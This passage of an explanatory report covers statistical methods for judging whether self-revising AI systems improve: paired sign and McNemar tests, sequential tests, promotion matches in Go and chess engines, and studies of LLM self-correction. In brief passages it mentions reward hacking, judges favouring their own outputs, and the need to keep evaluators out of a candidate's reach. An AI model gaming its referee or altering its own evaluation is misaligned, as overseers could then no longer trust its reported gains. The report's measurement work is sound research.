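# Measuring whether a self-revising AI system has improved: experimental designs, exact tests and unreliable referees

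## What counts as an improvement, and who decides

A self-revising AI system changes its own output, or part of itself, to get better results. Most current examples use a large language model, a program that is trained on a very large body of writing and produces text in reply to an instruction (the prompt). The system may change something as small as its answer to an arithmetic problem or as large as the code that runs it. Developers often report that the second version is better than the first, but whether it is depends on what changed, which tasks they used to compare the versions, and who or what judged the results.

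### The revision loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple revision loop. A model drafts a response to a task, writes feedback on the draft in a second call, and writes a revision in a third call, using the task, the earlier versions and the feedback. Feedback and revision repeat until the feedback contains a stop signal or the loop reaches a fixed limit, which was four rounds in the paper's experiments. In one example, the model drafts a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. It then writes feedback that this is slow and that the formula N(N+1)/2 gives the same sum directly, and it uses the formula in the revision.

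These steps don't establish that the revision is better, because the model that made the mistake also writes the criticism. In the same experiments, ChatGPT's feedback on mathematics problems was "everything looks good" for 94% of instances. The loop therefore needs a referee, meaning whatever decides which version is better.

The same loop can work on the system instead of the answer. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the parts that can change into the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and the scaffold around the model (its prompts, memory, tools and control logic). Changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to reverse. A proposer, often itself a language model, writes a changed version of the system (the candidate), someone tests it on a set of tasks, and a selection rule determines whether it replaces the current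 version (the incumbent) or is discarded. A bad revision of an answer spoils only one task, but a bad candidate that is installed affects every later task and becomes the starting point for the next proposal.

### The gain, and the tasks it refers to

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as the expected score of the new version minus that of the old one on the same population of tasks. If r(s, Z) is the score, between 0 and 1, of version s on a task Z drawn at random from the population P, then the quality of s is its average score, U(s) = E[r(s, Z)], and the gain is U(new) − U(old). Where every answer is either right or wrong, U is accuracy. The title refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for systems that learn from data,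 so Wu and colleagues ask for statistical evidence of a positive gain instead.

A test set is a sample, so a claim of improvement should specify the population of questions it covers. NIST's *New Report*, which the US standards institute released in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy also include the uncertainty from sampling the questions. A developer who writes that a revision "improves mathematical reasoning" is making a claim about generalized accuracy.

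A claim of improvement may also be about either the trained model or the training method. Wu and colleagues describe an automated loop that lowers the learning rate (a setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights), trains a candidate from the current model, and observes higher accuracy. The developer might claim that this candidate, once frozen, beats the current model, which can be tested by running frozen versions of both on freshly sampled tasks. Or the developer might claim that the lower learning rate is a better way to train. That requires repeated training runs under each setting, because an ordinary procedure may produce a single good candidate by luck.

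*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses two variances to distinguish claims about a finished version from claims about the procedure that produced it. The first, σ², is the variance in score when one finished version is given the same test repeatedly. The second, τ², is the variance in true quality among versions produced by separate runs of the same procedure. A claim about one finished version is subject only to σ², while a claim about the procedure is subject to σ² + τ². In the paper's experiments, σ was as high as 4.5 percentage points and τ ranged from 0 to 12.3. Testing a single version a hundred times reduces the uncertainty due to σ² but not the uncertainty due to τ².

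Published studies test the final system more often than they test the self-improvement loop that produced it. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) coded 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. About 60% tested the final system on tasks that were not used to select it, but only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results of each run. An AI assistant did much of the coding. In a random sample that a human also coded, the figures were lower, at 45% and 14%.

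### Repairs and breaks

When tasks are scored right or wrong, each one falls into one of four cells: right before and after the revision, wrong both times, wrong then right (a repair), or right then wrong (a break). Repairs and breaks together are the discordant pairs, the tasks that only one of the two versions gets right.

The rest of this report uses the example of a system that attempts 200 tasks. Its drafts are correct on 120 tasks and its revisions on 128. Two quite different histories could produce these totals.

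| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 116 | 110 |
| Right, then wrong (breaks) | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong, then right (repairs) | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 68 | 62 |
| Draft right | 120 | 120 |
| Revision right | 128 | 128 |

The number of right drafts is the first row plus the breaks. The number of right revisions is the first row plus the repairs. Subtract one from the other and the first row cancels, which leaves

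gain in accuracy = (repairs − breaks) / number of tasks.

Accuracy rises by (12 − 4)/200 in case A and (18 − 10)/200 in case B, which is 4 percentage points in both. The same totals could also come from 80 repairs and 72 breaks. The two cases differ in how strong the evidence against luck is, which exact tests can measure. They would also affect users differently, since case B damages more than twice as many good answers.

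In real results too, the net change in accuracy doesn't show how many answers a revision repaired or broke. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports that a second pass by Llama-3.1-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems repaired 381 wrong answers and broke 44 right ones. Accuracy rose by 25.5 points, but the model lost 19.1% of the answers it had originally got right. A small net change is also ambiguous. On the same problems, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before and after revision because its revision rule kept every answer, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus had a net loss of four right answers, from 27 repairs and 31 breaks.

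Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, rewrites the identity with rates. If p is the share of drafts that are right, c the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs, and b the share of right drafts that it breaks, then gain = (1 − p)c − pb. In case A, p is 60%, c is 12/80 or 15%, and b is 4/120 or about 3.3%. If c and b stayed the same on easier tasks where 90% of drafts were right, case A would show a loss of 1.5 points and case B a loss of more than 5, because only a tenth of the drafts could be repaired and the rest could be broken. In practice the rates may change too. Reitich treats them as properties of a particular operation on a particular population of tasks, and a gain measured on hard tasks cannot be assumed to carry over to easy ones.

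For the table, Reitich also requires the same tasks before and after, one pass rule for both, a fully specified operation between them, and two scores that measure the same property. The last condition excludes comparing whether an answer is right with whether a judge calls it right. No answer changes between those two scores, so the four cells describe the judge's mistakes.

### Three kinds of referee

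Madaan and colleagues used automatic metrics for tasks that had them, blind human choices between two outputs for other tasks, and GPT-4 in place of the human judges.

A checker is a program that decides correctness by a fixed rule, such as matching a reference answer or running a suite of unit tests (small programs that exercise a piece of code). It gives the same answer the same verdict every time, regardless of who wrote it. Guey and Bougault (2026) chose a checker for this reason in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, which tests whether models resist valid corrections to their own writing. Using a model to decide which corrections were valid would have let the suspected bias into the measurement. But a checker tests only what its rule covers. One edit in their experiment passed after adding a required name to a limerick, although a model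 judged that the edit had ruined the rhyme scheme.

Automated tests can pass work that people would reject. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 patches that AI models from 2024 and 2025 had written for real software issues. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests, even after an allowance for inconsistency in their own decisions. Their reasons ranged from poor style to code that failed to fix the issue. OpenAI has pointed out that tests can also reject valid solutions if they were written to validate one particular change. According to *The Calibration Floor* (2026), when a draft contains no answer that the program can extract, the revision gets a second chance to produce a readable one,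 and the result looks like self-correction.

Human raters can consider whether the work serves its purpose, including aspects that no rule covers. But they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. In a METR study, maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. The maintainers could not run the usual automated tests, so the result probably overstates everyday inconsistency, but human verdicts are clearly noisy too.

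A model judge is a language model that scores outputs or chooses between them. It can assess open-ended writing, for which no checker exists, at a fraction of the cost of human judges. Madaan and colleagues reported a correlation with human preferences of 82% on one task and 68% on another. However, a model judge's score does not guarantee the quality of work the judge cannot verify. Chen and colleagues list plausibility, length and self-generated wording among the features that can raise the score without improving quality. Anyone who relies on a model judge therefore needs to know its error rates.

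### What independence requires

The referee should share neither a model nor a context with the system, and the system should have no influence on the scoring.

The case for using a separate model as judge comes mostly from studies of self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked it. Some apparent self-preference in other studies may be incompetence, since a model that gets a question wrong will also misjudge other models' answers to it. To separate the two, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how a judge treats its own bad answers with how it treats similarly bad answers from a comparable model. The effect also depends on the task. Guey and Bougault found that models rejected 15.3% of verified fixes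 to their own drafts, while models that had not written the drafts rejected 20.4%. The difference was compatible with zero, but with only 85 drafts they could not rule out effects smaller than about 13 points.

Using a second judge with a different brand name is weak protection against shared bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies preference at the level of model families and cites evidence that judges favour models that merely function like them. Chen and colleagues use a coefficient, λ, to measure how much of the first judge's bias a second judge shares. If revision increases the first judge's bias, the second judge overstates the gain by λ times that increase. Suppose the first judge overrates polished prose, and revision adds 5 points of undeserved score through polish. A second judge with λ = 0.6 will then report a gain 3 points too high, however many fresh tasks it grades. Estimating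 λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as an executable check or an expert panel.

One argument for using a fresh session is that a model tends to approve its own work when its earlier reasoning is still in context. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes giving a fresh session only the finished text, and reports that this found errors better. The evidence is thin, because *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) re-analysed the data and found an F1 score of 28.6% for the fresh session and 27.1% for the same session. F1 combines the share of errors a reviewer finds with the share of its complaints that are justified, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance. A fresh session is sensible and easy to set up, but it can't be relied on to make a judge independent.

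Whether a self-revising system can influence its own scoring depends on what it can access. Wu and colleagues place the evaluator, the test data and the record of past tests in a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite or bypass. Chen and colleagues add that a final check should use tasks that played no role in choosing the version under test.

Even with all this in place, the second score can be higher for reasons other than improvement in the system. Outputs vary from run to run, so an unchanged system will sometimes do better the second time by chance. The gain may also come from the extra attempt, in which case a second try without feedback would have done as well. Referee error can produce a gain on its own if the referee passes more bad revisions than bad drafts, or fails more good drafts than good revisions. Finally, the system may engage in reward hacking, raising the referee's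 score without improving the work.

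## Exact paired tests and promotion matches before language models

Statisticians developed ways to account for chance when comparing two sets of results decades before language models existed. Developers of checkers, Go and chess programs adapted these methods to decide when a new version should replace an old one. Studies of self-revising language models use the same tests, usually with a less reliable referee.

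### A coin toss for each discordant pair

The sign test is the simplest test for paired data. A researcher subtracts the first measurement in each pair from the second, records only whether the difference is positive or negative, and calculates how often a fair coin would give at least as many heads as there are positives. The statisticians W. J. Dixon and A. M. Mood published a standard account of it in 1946. A year later the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced a test for pairs in which each measurement is a yes or a no. *Confidence intervals for difference in proportions for matched pairs* notes that the two tests amount to the same calculation for such data.

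The coin is fair because, if there is no gain, a repair and a break are equally likely. Call the probability of each q. A randomly drawn task is then discordant with probability 2q, and the chance that a discordant task is a repair is q/2q, or one half. Tasks that both versions get right, or both get wrong, drop out of the calculation. With R repairs among m discordant pairs, the one-sided p-value is the chance of at least R heads in m tosses:

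p = [C(m, R) + C(m, R+1) + … + C(m, m)] / 2^m

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of m, and the formula adds up one tail of the binomial distribution. A small p means that luck alone would rarely produce such a surplus of repairs. But p is not the probability that the revision is useless, which also depends on how plausible a gain was beforehand. If revision lowers accuracy, a repair is less likely than heads on a fair coin, so a false alarm is even rarer.

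In case A of the running example, 12 of the 16 discordant pairs are repairs. Sixteen coin tosses can fall in 65,536 ways, of which 2,517 contain 12 or more heads, so p is 0.038. In case B, 18 of the 28 discordant pairs are repairs and p is 0.092. Accuracy rises by 4 points in both cases, but only case A passes the conventional 5% threshold. Even case A would have failed if one of its repairs had been a break instead, because p would have been 0.105.

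These p-values are one-sided, which suits the question of whether to adopt a revision, provided the researcher chose that question before seeing the results. A two-sided test also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, which doubles the p-values to 0.077 and 0.185, so neither case passes.

### Why breaks cost evidence

Suppose the researcher had kept only the totals, 120 and 128 right out of 200, and not the pairing. The usual comparison treats these as results on two separate samples of tasks. The standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance variation) is then √(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.64 × 0.36/200), or about 4.9 percentage points. Dividing the 4-point gain by this gives a z of about 0.8 and a one-sided p of about 0.2. Both cases give this result because they have the same totals.

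Pairing helps because hard tasks tend to be hard for both versions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares the unpaired situation to two students who sat exams in different years: the one with the higher mark may have had the easier paper. If both sat the same paper, the difficulty of the questions affects both marks, and much of its effect cancels. In symbols, for the scores X and Y of two versions on the same task,

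Var(Y − X) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

The last term, the covariance, is large when the versions succeed and fail on the same tasks. In the running example, pairing reduces the variance of the difference on one task from 0.470 to 0.078 in case A and 0.138 in case B. Wang gives a similar comparison for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At around 50% accuracy, two models typically need to differ by 11 points without pairing, or 8 points with pairing, to reach two-sided significance at the 5% level.

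For large samples, the paired test reduces to a short formula:

z = (repairs − breaks) / √(repairs + breaks).

The numerator is the surplus of repairs over breaks, and the denominator is the typical size of a surplus that coin tosses would produce. Adding one repair and one break leaves the numerator unchanged and increases the denominator. The histories below all have a gain of 4 points on 200 tasks.

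| Repairs | Breaks | Paired z | Exact one-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2.83 | 0.004 |
| 12 (case A) | 4 | 2.00 | 0.038 |
| 18 (case B) | 10 | 1.51 | 0.092 |
| 80 | 72 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Each break therefore cancels a repair and also weakens the evidence that the revision process helped. A process that changes many answers in both directions could easily end up eight ahead by luck, but one that breaks nothing is unlikely to make eight repairs by luck. In case A, one more break would reduce the gain only from 4 points to 3.5 but would raise p from 0.038 to 0.072.

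### What "exact" covers

An exact test computes its p-value from the true distribution of the count if there is no gain, which here is the binomial. Other versions approximate it with a normal distribution. If the tasks are independent draws and there is no gain, the exact test's false positive rate is at most the chosen significance level, however small the sample.

The exact test gives fewer false positives than the nominal 5% because repairs come in whole numbers. With four discordant pairs, even four repairs give a p of 1/16 (0.0625), so no result can pass at 5%. With eight pairs, at least seven must be repairs, and the real false-positive rate is 3.5%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that this makes the exact test too conservative. They favour the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result.

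One of their examples concerns 21 children who had stem cell transplants. Seven developed over-sensitive airways afterwards and one lost the condition. Fagerland and colleagues report two-sided p-values of 0.070 from the exact test, 0.039 from mid-p and 0.034 from the large-sample formula. They recommend mid-p for any situation, and the large-sample formula only where small but frequent violations of the error rate are acceptable. Since the choice of test can move a result across the 5% threshold, researchers should make it before they see the data. Case B would fail either way, with a one-sided mid-p of 0.068.

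Only the arithmetic of an exact test is exact. The test does not check the referee's verdicts, so a referee that passes revisions more readily than equally good drafts biases the result toward finding an improvement. The test also cannot show what caused a gain.

The test also assumes that tasks are independent. Suppose the 200 tasks in case A are 50 questions, each in four wordings, and that all 12 repairs come from three questions and all four breaks from one. Counted by question, there are only three repairs and one break, and p is 5/16, or 0.31.

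Finally, the p-value is valid when the researcher fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. If there is no real gain, a researcher who tests once, after 16 discordant pairs, has a 3.8% chance of a false positive. One who tests after every discordant pair and stops at the first p below 0.05 has about an 8.8% chance by the sixteenth. Trying many candidates and keeping the best also makes false positives more likely, a problem that became pressing once systems began to revise themselves repeatedly.

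### Graded scores and ties

Many tasks have scores with more than two values, such as marks out of ten. The sign test still works on them, but it counts an improvement of one mark the same as an improvement of six. The paired permutation test, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher's work in the 1930s, also uses the size of the differences.

Suppose the marks of six essays change by +4, +3, +2, +1, −1 and 0 after revision, a total of +9. If revision had no effect, each essay's two marks were equally likely to have been the other way round, which would reverse the sign of the difference. The five non-zero differences therefore allow 2⁵, or 32, equally likely patterns of signs. Three of these give a total of 9 or more: the one with every sign positive, and the two in which only a difference of size 1 is negative. The p-value is 3/32, or 0.094. The sign test ignores the sizes of the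 changes and counts only that four of the five were improvements, which gives 6/32, or 0.19.

With 200 tasks there are too many patterns to list, so a program draws perhaps 10,000 at random. It counts those with a total at least as large as the real total, then adds one to both the count and the number of draws, because the real pattern is one of the possibilities.

The permutation test assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero when there is no gain. This is a stronger assumption than an average of zero, and revision can easily violate it. For example, a reviser that adds one mark to 90% of essays and takes nine marks from each of the others has an average gain of exactly zero. Yet there is a 35% chance that a sample of ten essays includes none that lost marks, in which case all ten differences are +1 and p is about 0.001. Right-or-wrong scores don't have this problem because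 their differences can only be +1, −1 or 0, so equal averages guarantee symmetry. For these scores, the permutation test gives the same p-value as the exact McNemar test.

All these tests set ties aside. A task that both versions get right carries no information about which is better, and reversing the sign of a zero difference changes nothing. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) also discards ties when deciding whether an AI agent should keep an edit to its own prompt. But ties affect the size of the gain. Twelve repairs and four breaks give p = 0.038 whether they occur among 16 tasks or 10,000. The gain is 50 percentage points in the first case and 0.08 in the second, so a report of the p-value should always include the gain and the total number of tasks.

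### Testing until the evidence is sufficient

A fixed sample is wasteful when the answer is clear early. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, worked on this problem in the 1940s for industrial quality control, where each test of a product takes time and money. His sequential probability ratio test lets a researcher check the evidence after every observation while still controlling the error rates.

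The researcher begins with two specific hypotheses about the discordant pairs, such as a null hypothesis that half are repairs and an alternative that 75% are. The researcher also chooses α, the chance of accepting the alternative when the null is true, and β, the chance of accepting the null when the alternative is true. These error rates set two thresholds, (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). With both rates at 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19.

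The likelihood ratio (how probable the results are under the alternative, divided by how probable they are under the null) starts at 1. A repair has probability 0.75 under the alternative and 0.5 under the null, so each repair multiplies the ratio by 1.5. A break has probability 0.25 under the alternative and 0.5 under the null, so each break halves the ratio. The researcher accepts the alternative if the ratio reaches 19, accepts the null if it falls to 1/19, and otherwise continues testing.

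Suppose the first ten discordant pairs are two repairs, a break and then seven repairs. The ratio after each pair is 1.5, 2.25, 1.13, 1.69, 2.53, 3.80, 5.70, 8.54, 12.8 and 19.2, and the test then stops in favour of the revision. It would have stopped after eight pairs if all had been repairs, and five breaks in a row at the start would have ended it against the revision. The ratio is 8.1 after the 12 repairs and 4 breaks of case A, and 1.4 after the 18 repairs and 10 breaks of case B. In both cases the researcher would need more tasks, unless the ratio had crossed a threshold earlier.

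The thresholds work because any sequence of results that ends at 19 is at least 19 times as probable under the alternative as under the null. The total probability of such sequences is at most 1 under the alternative, so it is at most 1/19, about 5.3%, under the null. This holds however often the researcher checks the results.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that when either hypothesis is true, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. If the true share of repairs lies between the two hypotheses, the test can run for a long time. In this example it tends to be slowest when about 63% of discordant pairs are repairs, because the ratio then does not tend to rise or fall. The result also exaggerates the effect, because a test that stops at the upper threshold has often stopped after a chance run of repairs. In the ten pairs above, 90% are repairs, compared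 with 75% under the alternative hypothesis.

### Promotion matches in checkers and Go

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, built an acceptance rule into a program that learned to play checkers. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes how the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Both scored positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights throughout a game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped early, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero.

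One game is a very weak acceptance test, because an Alpha no better than Beta would pass half the time. In the first series of 28 games the learning was erratic, and Samuel worried that Beta might adopt bad weights after a chance win, so he changed the rule to require a majority of wins. This makes a worse player less likely to pass. An Alpha with a 40% chance of winning each game passes a one-game test 40% of the time but wins a majority of seven games 29% of the time. An equal player still wins a majority of an odd number of games half the time, so a rule that passes equal players less often has to require more than a bare majority.

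AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned by playing itself, using a neural network to guide its search for moves. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues saved a candidate network after every 1,000 training steps and played it against the current best network in a 400-game match. If the candidate won more than 55% of the games, it became the new best player and generated the next training games. They required this margin over 50% "to avoid selecting on noise alone".

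This rule was strict. Winning more than 55% of 400 games means winning at least 221, and by the binomial distribution a candidate equal to the incumbent does that about 2.0% of the time. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes the rule as 55% or higher, which lowers the threshold to 220 wins and raises the chance to 2.6%. The rule also rejected most small improvements. A candidate with a true win rate of 52% passed only about one match in ten, and one with a true rate of 55% passed slightly less than half. The three-day training run had 700,000 steps, enough for about 700 matches, so even if every candidate had only equalled the incumbent, about 14 would have been promoted by chance.

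These figures assume that the games were independent. In promotion matches the program always played the move ranked highest by its search, so two fixed networks could in principle have repeated the same game. The search added some variety by randomly rotating or reflecting each position before passing it to the network. If some games were still near-copies, the 400 games provided less evidence than 400 independent games would have.

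DeepMind soon dropped the promotion match. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, which updated a single network continually and always used the latest version to generate games. AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. An equally strong player would do at least that well about 2.8% of the time. The result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the promotion match, because other parts of the training had changed too.

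Tian and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research, compared the two training procedures more directly. They trained a small network by each method for 12 hours, and the AlphaZero version won 100 games to none. They attributed the result to speed, since a system that doesn't wait for evaluation can learn from more games in the same time. The score clearly shows which finished network was stronger, but it is weak evidence about the methods themselves because each was used for only one training run. It suggests that a promotion test can do more harm by slowing training than the mistakes it prevents would do, at least in self-play, where later training can correct a bad update. The same reasoning would not apply to a system that installs a bad change and has no reliable signal to reveal it.

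Beating the previous version is also weaker evidence of progress than it appears, because a version can learn to beat its predecessor while getting worse against older opponents. Tian and colleagues used matches between consecutive versions of their Go program, ELF OpenGo, to calculate Elo ratings, a scale on which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. The ratings rose almost steadily, and they rose faster when the versions being matched were closer together in training. A tournament in which every version played every other showed a loss of strength between 300,000 and 400,000 training steps that did not appear in the ratings from consecutive matches. To guard against this problem, the team also tracked results against a fixed earlier model, which had won all 20 of its games against top professionals.

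### Stockfish and its paired openings

Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, a public system that distributes games across many computers. Most useful changes improve play only very slightly. A gain of 5 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of 50.7%. If every game had a winner, a fixed-size test would need about 52,000 games to distinguish that gain from none with false-positive and false-negative rates of 5%. AlphaGo Zero's threshold of 55% corresponds to a gain of about 35 points, so a 400-game match with that threshold would have rejected nearly all such changes.

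Fishtest uses a sequential test to reduce the number of games needed. Developers choose two Elo differences as hypotheses, and the system updates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as results arrive. With error rates of 5%, the thresholds of 19 and 1/19 become +2.94 and −2.94 on this logarithmic scale. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for authors of chess programs, recommends choosing the hypotheses according to the purpose of the change. For changes meant to add strength, the lower hypothesis is usually zero and the upper one a small gain. For changes meant only to tidy the code, common choices for strong programs are a loss of 5 points and zero, so the test checks that the new version is not appreciably weaker.

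Chess games between strong programs begin from a prepared opening, and many openings favour one side. Fishtest therefore has the two versions play each opening twice, with colours reversed, and treats the two games as one unit. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* lists five possible results for a pair, from two losses to two wins, with one win and one loss counted the same as two draws.

If an opening favours White so strongly that White always wins, two versions that play it once with each colour will each win once and lose once, so the pair of games does not falsely favour either one. Treating the games as independent would produce a large variance estimate, even though every pair has the same total. According to Stockfish's documentation, the five-result model of game pairs uses substantially less computing than counting wins, draws and losses separately. The difference between the two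 models also gives an estimate of how unbalanced the openings are.

Unlike McNemar's exact test, the resulting test has only approximate error rates. Wald's original method requires the probability of every result under each hypothesis, but an Elo difference alone doesn't determine how often pairs of games end in each of the five ways. Fishtest therefore estimates those frequencies from the games already played, choosing the values that best fit the data under each hypothesis. The approximation becomes accurate as the permitted error rates approach zero, and Stockfish's developers have checked many of the formulas by simulation.

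A change normally has to pass one test at a short time limit and then another at a longer one, since an idea that helps in fast games may not help in slow ones. Neither test gives a good estimate of how much strength the change added. *Creating my first test*, a guide to Fishtest, explains that the developers measure Elo separately, in regular progression and regression tests.

All these programs had unusually good referees. The rules of checkers, Go and chess existed before the programs, and no program could change them or win by making a bad move look persuasive. A finished game has an unambiguous result. Developers could also run a practically unlimited number of new games, whereas a set of test questions becomes less useful as developers keep using it to choose between versions.

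Getting reliable results still required some care. Samuel's program had to judge for itself who was ahead in unfinished games. AlphaGo Zero used one scoring convention in training and another in evaluation games, because human scoring rules don't give a clear result when a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. Fishtest depends on results from many contributors' computers, so Stockfish's developers check statistically for machines whose results differ too much from the rest.

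## Do models correct their own work? Claims and controls since 2023

Developers of game programs could tell which version was stronger from the results of finished games. In 2023, researchers who had language models revise their own work rarely had such a reliable test, and some reported large gains. Other researchers then repeated several of the experiments with stricter comparisons. Many of the gains shrank or disappeared when the model no longer had access to the true answer, or when the comparison method was allowed as many attempts as the revision loop.

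### The case for self-correction in 2023

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine, a loop of draft, feedback and revision, on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. With no further training, the models produced revisions that scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than their ordinary output. GPT-4 sped up 36.0% of slow programs with Self-Refine, compared with 27.3% without it. Its score for writing a text containing 20 to 30 given words rose from 15% to 45%, but its accuracy on school mathematics barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%.

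The largest gain, 49.2 points for GPT-4's conversational replies, is on a different scale because it is the difference between how often the revision won a head-to-head comparison (74.6%) and how often the draft won (25.4%). Two equally good versions would each win 50% of the time, so the revision beat an even split by 24.6 points.

The human judges in the blind comparisons were the paper's authors, who judged 150 pairs of outputs per task. When the task was to reverse the sentiment of a review, they preferred the revision in 75% of pairs and the draft in 21%. For conversational replies, they preferred the revision in 48% and the draft in 20%, with no preference in the rest. Hiding the labels prevents deliberate favouritism, but the revised reply in the paper's example is longer and more detailed than the draft, so a judge who knew the method could sometimes have guessed which output was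 the revision.

Madaan and colleagues also checked whether the feedback mattered. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. Feedback made less difference on speeding up code, where the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. In another experiment, human judges preferred one refined output to all four unrefined outputs from the same model. This is good evidence that revision improved open-ended writing in a way that extra drafts alone did not.

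In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) tested agents, which are language models that take a series of actions to complete a task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note on what went wrong. The next attempt starts from the beginning, with up to three such notes in the prompt. On AlfWorld, a set of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulated world, the agent completed 130 over 12 trials. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several documents, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 68% to 80% when it was given the relevant text. Its accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on the HumanEval programming problems but fell from 80% to 77% on another programming set, MBPP.

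The baseline agents in the Reflexion experiments were a useful control because they also had repeated trials but wrote no notes. On AlfWorld they stopped improving after six or seven trials, and on HotPotQA they never solved a question that they had failed the first time. The full method also scored 8 points higher than a version whose prompt included the previous attempt but no note about it. The notes therefore seem to have helped an agent that had already failed. But on HotPotQA the agent learned of its failure from a program that compared each answer with the true one, and a user with a new question has no true answer to compare against.

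### Stopping on the true answer

Oracle stopping means using the true answer to decide when to stop revising. It can produce a large gain in accuracy even if the system has no ability to correct its mistakes. Suppose each attempt at a question is correct with probability 0.6, independently of earlier attempts. If the system stops as soon as an answer is right, its accuracy is 1 − 0.4², or 84%, with up to two attempts and 93.6% with up to three.

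In the running example of 200 tasks, such a system gets 120 right on the first try and tries the other 80 again. On average it gets 48 of those right, for a total of 168. The four-cell table would show 48 repairs and no breaks, and the exact test would give a p-value of less than one in a trillion. But the test treats each change as a fair coin toss between a repair and a break, and a system that never reopens a right answer cannot break one.

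Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much self-correction depended on access to the true answers. They ran up to two rounds of review and revision on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and HotPotQA. In one condition they used the true answer to determine when to stop revising, while in the other the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

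| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Revised, with true answers | Revised, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | not run | 90.0 |
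| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | not run | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | GSM8K | 62.0 | not run | 36.5 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | not run | 36.5 |

Every result improved with the true answers and got worse without them. The improvements on CommonSenseQA mean little, because random guessing would produce similar or larger ones. Each question has five options, so a system told that its answer is wrong can guess among the other four, and then among the remaining three. Two rounds of guessing would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached. They would raise GPT-4 from 82% to 91%, which is higher than it reached by reviewing its reasoning.

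The losses without true answers vary more than the table suggests. GPT-3.5 answered the full test sets, but the other models answered only 200 questions per benchmark, or 100 for HotPotQA. GPT-4-Turbo lost three questions on GSM8K and two on CommonSenseQA, and with one alternative feedback prompt it lost only one on each. Those results are compatible with no change. The drops for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA and for Llama-2 on both benchmarks are far too large to be due to chance.

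Madaan and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in their own mathematics results. When they allowed revision only of wrong answers, GPT-3.5's gain rose from zero to 4.8 points. They presented this as an indication of what external signals could add, which is fair as long as the gain isn't counted as self-correction.

### Chance repairs and the redraft control

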